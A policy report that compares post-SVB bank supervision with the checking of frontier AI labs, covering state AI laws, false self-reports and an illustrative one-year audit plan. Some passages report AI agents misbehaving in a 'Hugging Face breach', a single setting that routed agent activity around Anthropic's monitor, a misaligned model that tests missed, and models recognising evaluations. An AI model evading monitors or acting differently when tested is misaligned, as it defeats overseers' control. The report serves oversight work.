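Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served mainly technology companies and their investors. Its assets grew from $71 billion to over $211 billion between 2019 and 2021, and it invested much of the new money in long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value and customers began to withdraw deposits. On 8 March 2023, the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after. California's banking regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

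Supervisors had known about many of Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses before it failed. The Federal Reserve reviewed its own work in April 2023 and counted 31 open findings at the time of the failure, about three times as many as at similar banks. Supervisors had issued 54 findings since 2019. Twelve of the open findings were of the more urgent kind. Fifteen had been open for more than 16 months, and the oldest dated from June 2019.

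Examiners didn't issue the most important formal finding until November 2022, less than four months before the collapse. In their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations, they had noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest rate risk, but mentioned them only in written advisories or in conversation. The bank had been breaching its own long-term limits on this risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it responded to a breach by changing its assumptions about how long customers would keep their deposits, which lowered the measured risk without reducing the actual risk.

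Supervisors were also slow to act on the findings they did issue. In November 2021 they told the bank in six findings that its management of liquidity (its ability to meet withdrawals) fell below expectations. They considered lowering its governance rating that autumn, but another team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months earlier, so they waited for more evidence and didn't lower the rating until August 2022.

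That rating created a presumption that the Fed would take informal enforcement action. Staff began drafting a memorandum of understanding, in which the bank would have agreed to fix specific problems. They worked on it for more than seven months, partly because several offices had to agree and partly because they were considering whether to add findings from upcoming examinations. The bank failed before they delivered it.

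Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. No formal policy required this, but the pressure had led some to stop pursuing problems. In 2021, supervisors told SVB to expect a memorandum on its information technology, then dropped it because they thought policymakers would not support it. San Francisco supervisors also usually sought agreement from the Fed's board staff in Washington before changing a rating, and needed their approval for enforcement against a bank of SVB's size. The Fed's supervision staff also shrank by 3 per cent between 2016 and 2022, while the banking industry's assets grew by 37 per cent.

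The reviewers found it difficult to judge how much the change in policy had contributed. They were also assessing their own institution, under a vice chair who had replaced the one responsible for that policy. The dates are harder to dispute, and they show that SVB could leave findings open for years without serious consequences. According to the review, SVB's board often treated findings as "a compliance exercise". Senior managers' pay through 2022 depended on short-term profits and share returns, with no measure of risk.

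### What American bank supervisors have changed since

American supervisors have responded by issuing fewer kinds of findings and closing them faster. On 29 October 2025, Aiken and Williams (2025) gave the Fed's examiners new instructions in *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*. Orrick (2025) summarises these as telling examiners to prioritise risks that could materially affect a bank's finances over gaps in procedure or documentation.

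The Federal Reserve's *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (April 2026) also changes how examiners close findings. If a bank's internal auditors are competent and have confirmed that a problem is fixed, examiners should assess that work and normally rely on it. They must not keep a finding open to test whether a completed fix lasts. Simpson Thacher (2025) explained that, under the earlier version, examiners watch for the problem afterwards and hold the bank accountable if it returns. A bank that reports a serious weakness itself and promptly starts a reasonable fix will usually get only an informal "observation", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026).

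The other two federal bank supervisors, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), have reviewed their old findings. Bloomberg Law's *FDIC Tells Staff to Narrow Bank Examinations Ahead of Final Rule* reports that the FDIC told examiners in a December memo to restructure or close findings that did not fit the new focus. The OCC announced a comprehensive review of its outstanding findings in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OCC Joins Fed Push to Trim Supervisory Red Flags Issued to Banks* (2026).

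In August the OCC and FDIC made the narrower standard binding. Under their *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), examiners may issue a finding if a bank has departed from generally accepted standards of prudent operation in a way that has materially harmed its finances, could reasonably be expected to do so, or threatens the deposit insurance fund with a material loss. They may also issue one if the bank has broken a banking law, though the agencies intend to do this only for substantive violations, such as repeated ones. The rule took effect on 2 November, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026). The Fed did not join the rule but has similar standards in its guidance.

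Lesser weaknesses become observations, which a bank may ignore. Examiners may not formally track whether the bank has acted on them, as Arnold & Porter's *OCC and FDIC Overhaul Bank Supervision MRAs and Enforcement Framework* (2026) points out. Failing to fix the weakness behind a formal finding is not in itself an unsafe practice, so to take enforcement action for an unsafe practice, a supervisor must show that the weakness meets a higher standard of likely harm.

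Supporters of the change also cite SVB. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued in July 2026 that the bank had dozens of open findings and failed anyway, so "more findings do not equal better supervision". The Fed's list gives her argument some support, since only seven of the 31 findings were about liquidity or interest rates, while 13 were about computer systems and data. The OCC and FDIC add that examiners often kept findings open long after a bank had fixed the problem, which inflated the count and distracted boards. They also argue that a sharp rise in interest rates was reasonably foreseeable throughout 2022, so their new standard would have allowed a finding about SVB's exposure.

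Opponents told the agencies that weak procedures are an early warning of financial trouble, and that banks may now neglect their controls to improve their financial results. The agencies replied that nobody had demonstrated the link between weak procedures and financial trouble, and that it did not match their experience. When the first principles came out, Michael Barr, who had led the Fed's review of SVB, warned against narrowing supervision. The central term, "material financial risk", is also unclear. *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire* (Campbell, 2026) reports that banks, credit unions and supervisors all objected to a related proposal on bank ratings because it leaves the term undefined.

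The old rules already let examiners act on SVB's interest rate risk, and the new ones would have too. Supervisors did not see that risk as material until late 2022, so they did not examine it thoroughly before then. A rule that reserves most findings for material risks would not have corrected that misjudgement. Relying on internal audit would also have been risky, since the Fed found weaknesses in SVB's audit department in 2022. Closing a finding promptly is fairer to a bank that has fixed the problem, but someone independent should retest the fix later.

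A test of material financial harm would work poorly for AI labs. If a model helped someone build a biological weapon, most of the victims would be outside the company, and a lab with weak safeguards can be very profitable. Because such disasters are rare, a supervisor also has to rely heavily on procedures and records, which American bank examiners are now supposed to treat as secondary.

### Do firms keep promises without sanctions?

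After the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, the chemical industry wanted to regain public trust. In 1989, its main American trade association began requiring members to join a programme called Responsible Care. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution and safety. At first, the programme did not require outsiders to verify members' progress and had no explicit penalty for those that fell short.

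Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the result in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the toxic emissions that American factories reported to the government between 1987 and 1996, and compared each company's emissions with those expected from factories of the same size and industry. Companies that joined the programme tended to be dirtier than average already. After it started, members improved more slowly than non-members.

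The companies were not assigned to the programme at random, and the emissions figures were self-reported. But Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reached a similar conclusion in 2013 with a different method, estimating that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent. Their companion study found that membership greatly reduced accidents. An explosion is expensive for the company, whereas much of the harm from pollution falls on neighbours. The association later made outside certification compulsory.

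*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, 2010) examines which promises firms keep. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for firms that look for their own violations, disclose them and correct them. Short and Toffel followed industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, and compared later compliance at plants that had committed to police themselves with compliance at other plants.

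Plants were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. They were less likely to if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions or had poor records. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can add to ordinary enforcement but not replace it. This study was not an experiment either, and better-run plants may have been more willing to volunteer. Still, it suggests that regularly inspecting all the AI labs would do more to make them keep voluntary promises than threatening one lab after a scandal, and that promises from the lab with the worst record most need checking.

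### Penalties for frontier AI companies

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three state laws, which impose similar duties and set low maximum fines.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit a year later | AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 |
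| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission, through the AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

A company with €20 billion in turnover could face a European fine of up to €600 million. In the American states, the maximum fine depends largely on how a court counts violations. If a lab skipped a promised test for 20 models and a court counted each as a separate violation, the maximum would be $20 million in California and $58 million in Illinois ($1 million plus 19 × $3 million). If the court counted them as one continuing failure, the maximum would be $1 million in either state.

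Even the higher penalties may not deter a lab that saves a lot of money by skipping tests, because the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught has to exceed the savings. That chance may be low in California, which has no inspectorate. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the attorney general has to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and suspicion.

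### When a false self-report breaks the law

The state laws also prohibit some false or misleading self-reports. The Illinois General Assembly's Act, which closely follows California's wording, forbids a large developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about whether it has implemented or complied with its safety framework. A separate ban covers such statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models and how the developer manages that risk. Neither ban applies to statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances.

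Suppose a lab announces that it finished all its required biological tests before releasing a model, but it had in fact missed one.

| What happened inside the lab | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The compliance manager checked the test logs, but a software fault had recorded the missing test as complete | Protected: honest and reasonable |
| The manager assumed the tests were complete and never looked | Probably a violation: honest but hard to call reasonable |
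| The manager knew about the missing test | A violation |
| The lab said only that it "takes testing seriously" | No violation, because nobody can show that the statement is false |

In the second case, the company has the same reason to check its records as a manager who signs an attestation. The ban also makes the attorney general's work easier, because he can use the log alone to show that the announcement was false, and doesn't need experts to judge whether the safeguards were adequate.

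As the fourth case shows, the ban's main weakness is that it encourages vague wording, as does the duty to follow a framework. It therefore works best alongside a duty to report specific facts. In Illinois, the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also covers smaller developers, but only large developers can be fined for a false statement.

The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk extends beyond the framework that the law requires, so it could apply to a document that a lab describes as voluntary, such as Anthropic's Risk Report, if the company misstated a catastrophic risk there. A court would still have to decide what counts as "material".

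The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for answers to the regulator. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. Covering incomplete answers is useful because a company can mislead a regulator by leaving things out, even if everything it says is true.

### The first allegations

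An early public allegation under SB 53 depended on the wording of a company's framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, said that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" risk in cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

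*Fortune* reported that OpenAI was confident it had complied. The company said the extra safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that its framework was ambiguous on this point. An attorney general bringing the case would have to show what the framework's wording meant before showing that OpenAI had breached it.

In late November, the European AI Office was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic questions in its inquiries into escaped AI agents. Neither case has yet tested whether a large fine would survive in court. The New York and Illinois penalties have not yet taken effect.

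### Levers for voluntary promises

The White House accord has no fines, so a supervisor or outside checker who finds a breach has to rely on other pressures. The simplest is to publish the finding. From 2009, OSHA issued press releases about fines above a certain amount. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Matthew Johnson compared the effects of cases just above and just below that cutoff. Other workplaces nearby complied better after a press release, and OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to get the same improvement. But those press releases reported an official penalty, and a campaign group's blog post may worry a company less.

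A board committee can act faster than a court. It could delay a launch or cut an executive's bonus until a repair passes its retest. But Silicon Valley Bank's directors did not get adequate information from managers or hold them accountable, so a lab's committee should receive findings directly from the auditor. For each finding, the auditor should include the original deadline and the result of each retest.

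Large customers can write a lab's safety promises into their contracts. A hospital group that buys access to a model could require the lab to report any breach of its safety framework within a week and to let the group cancel without a penalty. But small customers have little bargaining power, and customers of any size may care more about reliability than about a remote risk to strangers.

Insurers have a financial reason to check what a company says. In 2022 Travelers, an American insurer, sued to cancel a cyber policy because the customer had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. An insurer could similarly refuse to pay a lab that had misdescribed its safeguards. But insurers will struggle to price disasters that have never happened, and the largest labs may choose to go without insurance.

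Government purchasing is potentially stronger because, under federal law, a company that makes false claims for payment can owe up to three times the government's loss. A whistleblower can bring the case and keep a share of the money. In 2022 Aerojet Rocketdyne, a rocket engine maker, paid $9 million to settle allegations that it had misrepresented its cybersecurity to win contracts. The former employee who brought the case received $2.61 million. The government could write the accord's four layers of control into its AI contracts, and a lab that falsely certified them would then risk these damages as well as embarrassment.

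Deception law may apply even without a contract. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long treated a company that breaks its privacy policy as deceiving its customers. Facebook settled such a case in 2012 by accepting an order about its future conduct, and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had broken the order. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, so an early case against a lab would mainly make its later promises enforceable.

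To win, the FTC would have to show that the statement was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their choices. A promise about biological weapons may have little effect on the choice of a customer who wants help with a spreadsheet, even if it matters greatly to the public. Investors may have a better claim if a company misdescribes its safety practices when it sells shares, because a serious breach could affect the value of the business. Neither consumer protection law nor securities law stops a company from openly withdrawing a promise before breaking it.

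## A one-year checking plan for a frontier AI company

A team that has a year to check one lab has to combine these methods and decide how many days to spend on each. Suppose a lab has made twelve safety commitments. In a year it releases eight models, carries out 150 evaluation runs and grants 400 safeguard exceptions, each of which switches off a filter for a customer or an employee. Three checkers work on the lab full time for 200 days each, for a total of 600 staff days. All numbers in this plan are illustrative.

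### The plan

Of the 150 evaluation runs, 60 test for severe risks and 90 are routine. Of the 400 exceptions, 80 involve biological, chemical or cyber risks and 320 are ordinary. The team reads every record in both higher-risk groups, and samples 40 routine runs and 54 ordinary exceptions. If 5 per cent or more of the records in either sampled group are faulty, that group's sample has at least a 95 per cent chance of including a faulty one.

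| Commitment | Method and evidence | Sample and timing | Staff days | Go deeper if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test every model for severe risks before release | File review: test logs against customers' first invoices | All 8 releases, within two weeks of each | 8 × 3 = 24 | Any test finished after the release |
| Report evaluation scores accurately | File review: raw answers and computing logs | All 60 severe-risk runs as they finish; 40 routine runs in December | 60 × 1 + 40 × ¼ = 70 | A score does not match, or the register omits a run |
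| Approve every safeguard exception in advance, with an end date | File review: last year's register against the filter settings | All 80 high-risk exceptions and 54 others, in February | 134 at 5 a day ≈ 27, plus 1 for a matching program = 28 | One high-risk exception, or two others, lacked approval |
| Let only approved staff copy model weights | Inspection: storage logs against the list of grants | Every grant, in May | 15 | Anyone without a grant got in |
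| Keep models under test off the internet | Inspection: a harmless program tries to reach an outside server | Every test environment, on one random day a quarter | 4 × 5 = 20 | The program gets through |
| Answer monitoring alerts within 30 minutes | Inspection: test alerts | 14 random hours during the year | 14 × ½ + 1 = 8 | Any response is late |
| Monitor all internal AI agents | Inspection: computing logs against the monitor's records, and attempts to evade it | March and September | 2 × 15 = 30 | Any agent runs unseen |
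| Publish a full risk report twice a year | Desk review: the full list of models, and the private evidence for two claims | Both reports | 2 × 10 = 20 | A public claim is firmer than the evidence |
| Protect staff who report concerns | Private interviews and the register of reports | 20 random employees, in June | 20 × ½ + 5 = 15 | Anyone describes retaliation |
| Report serious incidents on time | File review: incident tickets against alerts | All serious tickets and 59 minor ones, in July | 12 | A "minor" ticket describes a serious incident |
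| Block requests for help with biological weapons | Tests from ordinary customer accounts | 200 disguised requests, in April and November | 2 × 20 = 40 | The lab blocks fewer than 95 per cent |
| Let testers delay a release | Inspection: release meetings and private interviews | 3 of the 8 releases, drawn at random | 3 × 4 = 12 | The testers contradict the minutes |

The twelve checks take 294 days. The team spends another 40 on preparation, mostly in January, when it words the statements and collects complete lists. It sets aside 120 days for two deep dives, 50 for retesting repairs, 60 for writing reports and hearing the lab's replies, and 36 for incidents, which brings the total to 600 days.

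Some of these estimates come from real work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a March 2026 pilot in which one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. The employee found that changing a single setting could route an agent's activity around the monitor. The plan allows the same amount of time, 15 working days, for each monitoring check.

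Incidents are harder to budget for. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, planned to spend two days on site at OpenAI investigating how its agents had behaved in the Hugging Face breach, but needed six. They had to analyse about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries, using AI tools that cost roughly $400,000. A similar incident could use up much of the invented team's reserve and would need a separate computing budget.

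Investigating the models themselves takes much longer. Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would spend four months inside OpenAI, investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. At 21 working days a month, that is 504 staff days, nearly as many as the 600 in this whole plan. The plan may therefore be enough to check whether a lab does what it says, but not whether its models are safe.

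### One commitment from claim to closure

In January the lab states in a questionnaire that a manager approved all 400 of last year's safeguard exceptions in advance and that each ended on its stated date. The team writes a yes-or-no test for each file. A file passes if someone with authority approved the exception before it began and the filter came back on by the end date.

In February, four of the 80 high-risk exceptions fail the test, and so do two of the 54 ordinary exceptions in the sample. In all six cases, the filter stayed off after the end date. The team has read every high-risk file, so it knows that exactly four failed. It estimates that about 12 of the 320 ordinary exceptions failed (320 × 2/54).

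The lab replies that managers had agreed to extend the exceptions but forgot to update the register. The team asks for messages sent before the original end dates. The lab produces them for two of the high-risk cases, and the team regrades those as record-keeping faults. Nobody can find an approval for the other two, where the filters stayed off for 19 and 47 days too long.

One such case is enough to start a deep dive. A biologist and an engineer spend 15 days each reading what the two customers asked the unfiltered model during those 66 days. They find nothing dangerous, but they learn that nobody at the lab had checked. The filter stayed off because the end date is a note in a spreadsheet, and an employee has to remember to switch the filter back on.

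On 31 March, the team issues an urgent finding that requires the lab's software to restore each filter automatically by 30 June. The lab reports on 12 June that the software now does this.

In September the team sets up three dummy exceptions that end at midnight on a Saturday. Two filters come back on, but the third stays off because the lab granted that exception through an older tool that its engineers had overlooked. The finding stays open with its original deadline, and the lab retires the old tool in October. In November the team repeats the test and reads the file of every exception that has ended since the change. All of them pass. The team closes the finding on 2 December, 155 days late, and the lab corrects its questionnaire.

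### The same plan with one checker

With a third of the staff, the plan has to fit into 200 days.

| Work | Three checkers | One checker | Assurance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep dives | 120 | 0 | Contradictory records stay unexplained |
| Evaluation runs | 70 | 20 | The checker reads 20 random severe-risk runs out of 60 and no routine ones |
| Alerts, risk reports, staff concerns, incidents and release meetings | 67 | 15 | The checker draws one of the five by lot |
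| Biological safeguards, monitoring and internet access | 90 | 45 | Half as many tests, so a fault can last twice as long before a test finds it |
| Tests before release | 24 | 8 | The checker compares dates but does not examine the tests |
| Safeguard exceptions | 28 | 17 | Nothing is known about the 320 ordinary ones |
| Access to model weights | 15 | 15 | None |
| Preparation, retests, reports and reserve | 186 | 80 | Fewer retests, and little time for an incident |

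A single checker should cut the deep dives first. They take the most time, and one person is unlikely to be good at both reading test logs and interviewing executives. Without the broad checks, she would also have little evidence about what to examine in depth. Losing the deep dives is still serious. In the example, she would find the two filters that stayed off without approval, but she would have to ask the lab to review what the customers had done, and its answer would be another self-report.

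The next largest loss is in checking the severe-risk runs. If one of the 60 is faulty, three checkers will certainly read it, while one checker has a 33 per cent chance of reading it. Each of the five commitments in the lottery has a 20 per cent chance of being checked, so the lab has less reason to keep it.

The "minimalist" review that Homewood and colleagues describe would be a cheaper way to cover all twelve commitments. In it, a large accounting firm relies on sources such as published documents and organisation charts, and does not break the framework down into specific controls. This could suit a lab that has never had a review, but such documents mostly show what the lab intends to do. A lone checker would learn more by testing a few commitments against logs and listing the ones she did not test.

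### Where banks are a poor guide

Bank supervisors can compare a bank with dozens of others. The ECB's study of property loans had 22 inspected banks and 44 in its comparison group. The nearest equivalent for AI, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, had four participants: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. With so few labs to compare, a checker does better to compare each lab's results with its own from the previous quarter and with a minimum standard set in advance.

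AI models also change faster than bank loans. A loan from 2024 is much the same when an examiner reads its file in 2026, but the invented lab releases a model about every six and a half weeks. METR's review of one argument about one Anthropic model took longer than that, at a little over seven weeks. Checking only finished models can also miss dangers that arise earlier. The Hugging Face breach arose well before the stage at which outsiders usually test a model, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026).

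Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each conclusion state the assumptions it depends on and lapse when one of them stops being true. A team could write, for example, "Models under test cannot reach the internet, as long as the lab does not change the network settings we examined on 4 May." Only favourable conclusions should lapse, because otherwise a lab could get rid of a bad finding by changing a setting. Brundage and colleagues would reserve periodic deep reviews for things that change slowly, such as governance, and use automated monitoring for things that change daily.

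A leaked loan file mainly hurts the bank and its customer, but a leaked method for getting round a biological safeguard could hurt anyone. Anthropic gives this risk as one reason for not publishing all its safety evidence, along with the commercial value of information about computing and training. Reviewers can add to the risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at listed companies between 2000 and 2020.

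When evidence is withheld, outsiders cannot give a second opinion on it, which would be especially useful where experts may disagree about what it means. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from its autumn assessment had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to weigh it. The best available remedy is for a second reader, from a public body or another evaluator, to study the full text under the same security rules and state publicly whether they agree.

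Specialists are scarce, and many have ties to the labs. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. Law professor Lilian Edwards calls giving auditors desks among the staff "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire, now one of its four outside assessors, for over $5 billion, though Mowshowitz notes that Goodfire is said to have turned OpenAI down. An adviser to the Carnegie study of California's law now works at OpenAI.

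Chiodo's standard makes sense for judging whether a lab's methods are adequate, but checking compliance takes fewer specialists. In the full plan, the severe-risk runs, monitoring, internet access and biological safeguards take 150 days of expert work. If half the deep-dive time also needs an expert, expert work comes to 210 of the 600 days, or 35 per cent. American law makes some senior bank examiners wait a year before taking paid work at a bank they have supervised, and a contract could impose the same rule on AI checkers.

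Loan losses are the hardest part of bank supervision to replace when checking AI companies. When a bank understates its bad loans, borrowers eventually fail to pay, and everyone can see how wrong the bank was. Examiners can also use those losses to judge their own work. AI companies have no agreed equivalent, and even their internal tests may be poor measures of model behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to find out how well OpenAI's tests capture behaviour such as deception.

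One partial substitute is to test whether a lab's checks catch a known fault. For example, Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in a model nicknamed "Hacker-Opus", even though the model was very willing to take part in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. A supervisor could repeat such tests every quarter and publish the share of known faults that each lab catches. The results would not show whether the checks catch faults that nobody has thought of. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) instead has evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. This avoids the need for a single measure, but the result then depends on which claims the developer is willing to state.

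Some models also show signs of recognising when they are being tested. Charnock and colleagues cite a 2026 report that found such signs in OpenAI's o3. Evaluation results may therefore not describe ordinary behaviour, so a checker should compare them with records of everyday use.

### What a contract can settle and what needs a statute

A willing lab could accept most of the plan tomorrow.

| What the checker needs | What a contract can provide | What a statute can add |
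|---|---|---|
| Access | The same systems and records as the lab's own risk team, and interviews with staff | Access to labs that refuse, and a duty on named people to answer |
| Complete records | Daily logs, and full lists before the checker draws a sample | Records from cloud providers without the lab's consent |
| Surprise | Tests at any time within an agreed period, with one senior person informed | Entry without notice |
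| Publication | Redaction only for listed reasons, and the right to say what the lab withheld | A public body that reads the full text |
| Repairs | Deadlines, retests and reports to the board | Fines, and orders to stop using a model |
| Independence | A year's fee in advance, and a waiting period before joining a lab | Auditors whom the state assigns and pays from a common pool |

Labs have already agreed to parts of the middle column. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on scope, disputes, interviews, conflicts of interest, waiting periods and publication. Under Apollo Research's terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

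The terms on interviews are more restrictive. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report that it declined. The rule protects OpenAI against a careless remark by one engineer. It would also let the company keep an accurate remark out of the report if no record supported it, so a checker who hears something important in an interview should immediately look for a log or message that supports it.

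Contracts are weakest when the two sides disagree about access. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's claim that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. The limits could leave Apollo unable to tell whether OpenAI's models can act against users or whether its safeguards would detect this. A better contract would list the systems the checker can access, set a deadline for answering each request and require the lab to explain any refusal. It could also bar the lab from ending the work early except over a security breach. But a lab determined to keep a checker out could still break the contract and pay damages.

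Charnock and colleagues expect that while the arrangements are voluntary, developers will be less willing to accept unannounced reviews or to give evaluators a right to report serious concerns to the government. They also point out that a lab takes on legal and reputational risks when it lets evaluators in, and that competitors can avoid those risks by refusing. A statute would remove that disadvantage by applying the same rules to every lab.

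A lab's lawyers may advise against giving board minutes or incident reports to a checker, because a court can order their disclosure even if the checker's contract requires secrecy. A federal court, for example, ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a data breach report that a security consultant had prepared for it. Legislators could let a supervisor receive such documents in confidence and limit their use in private lawsuits, while leaving the supervisor free to act on them.

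Dario Amodei, quoted by Gyges, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. The OCC does keep examiners permanently at American banks with more than $500 billion in assets, but it has legal authority to do so. Meat inspectors have even more power, since an American slaughterhouse may not slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present. Under a similar rule, an AI lab could not start its riskiest training runs without a supervisor in the building. No lab has offered this, and it would be unwise until there are enough supervisors who understand what they are watching.

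A smaller legal change could come sooner. California already requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The legislature could let the office choose one summary a year at random from each developer and demand the full assessment and the records behind it.
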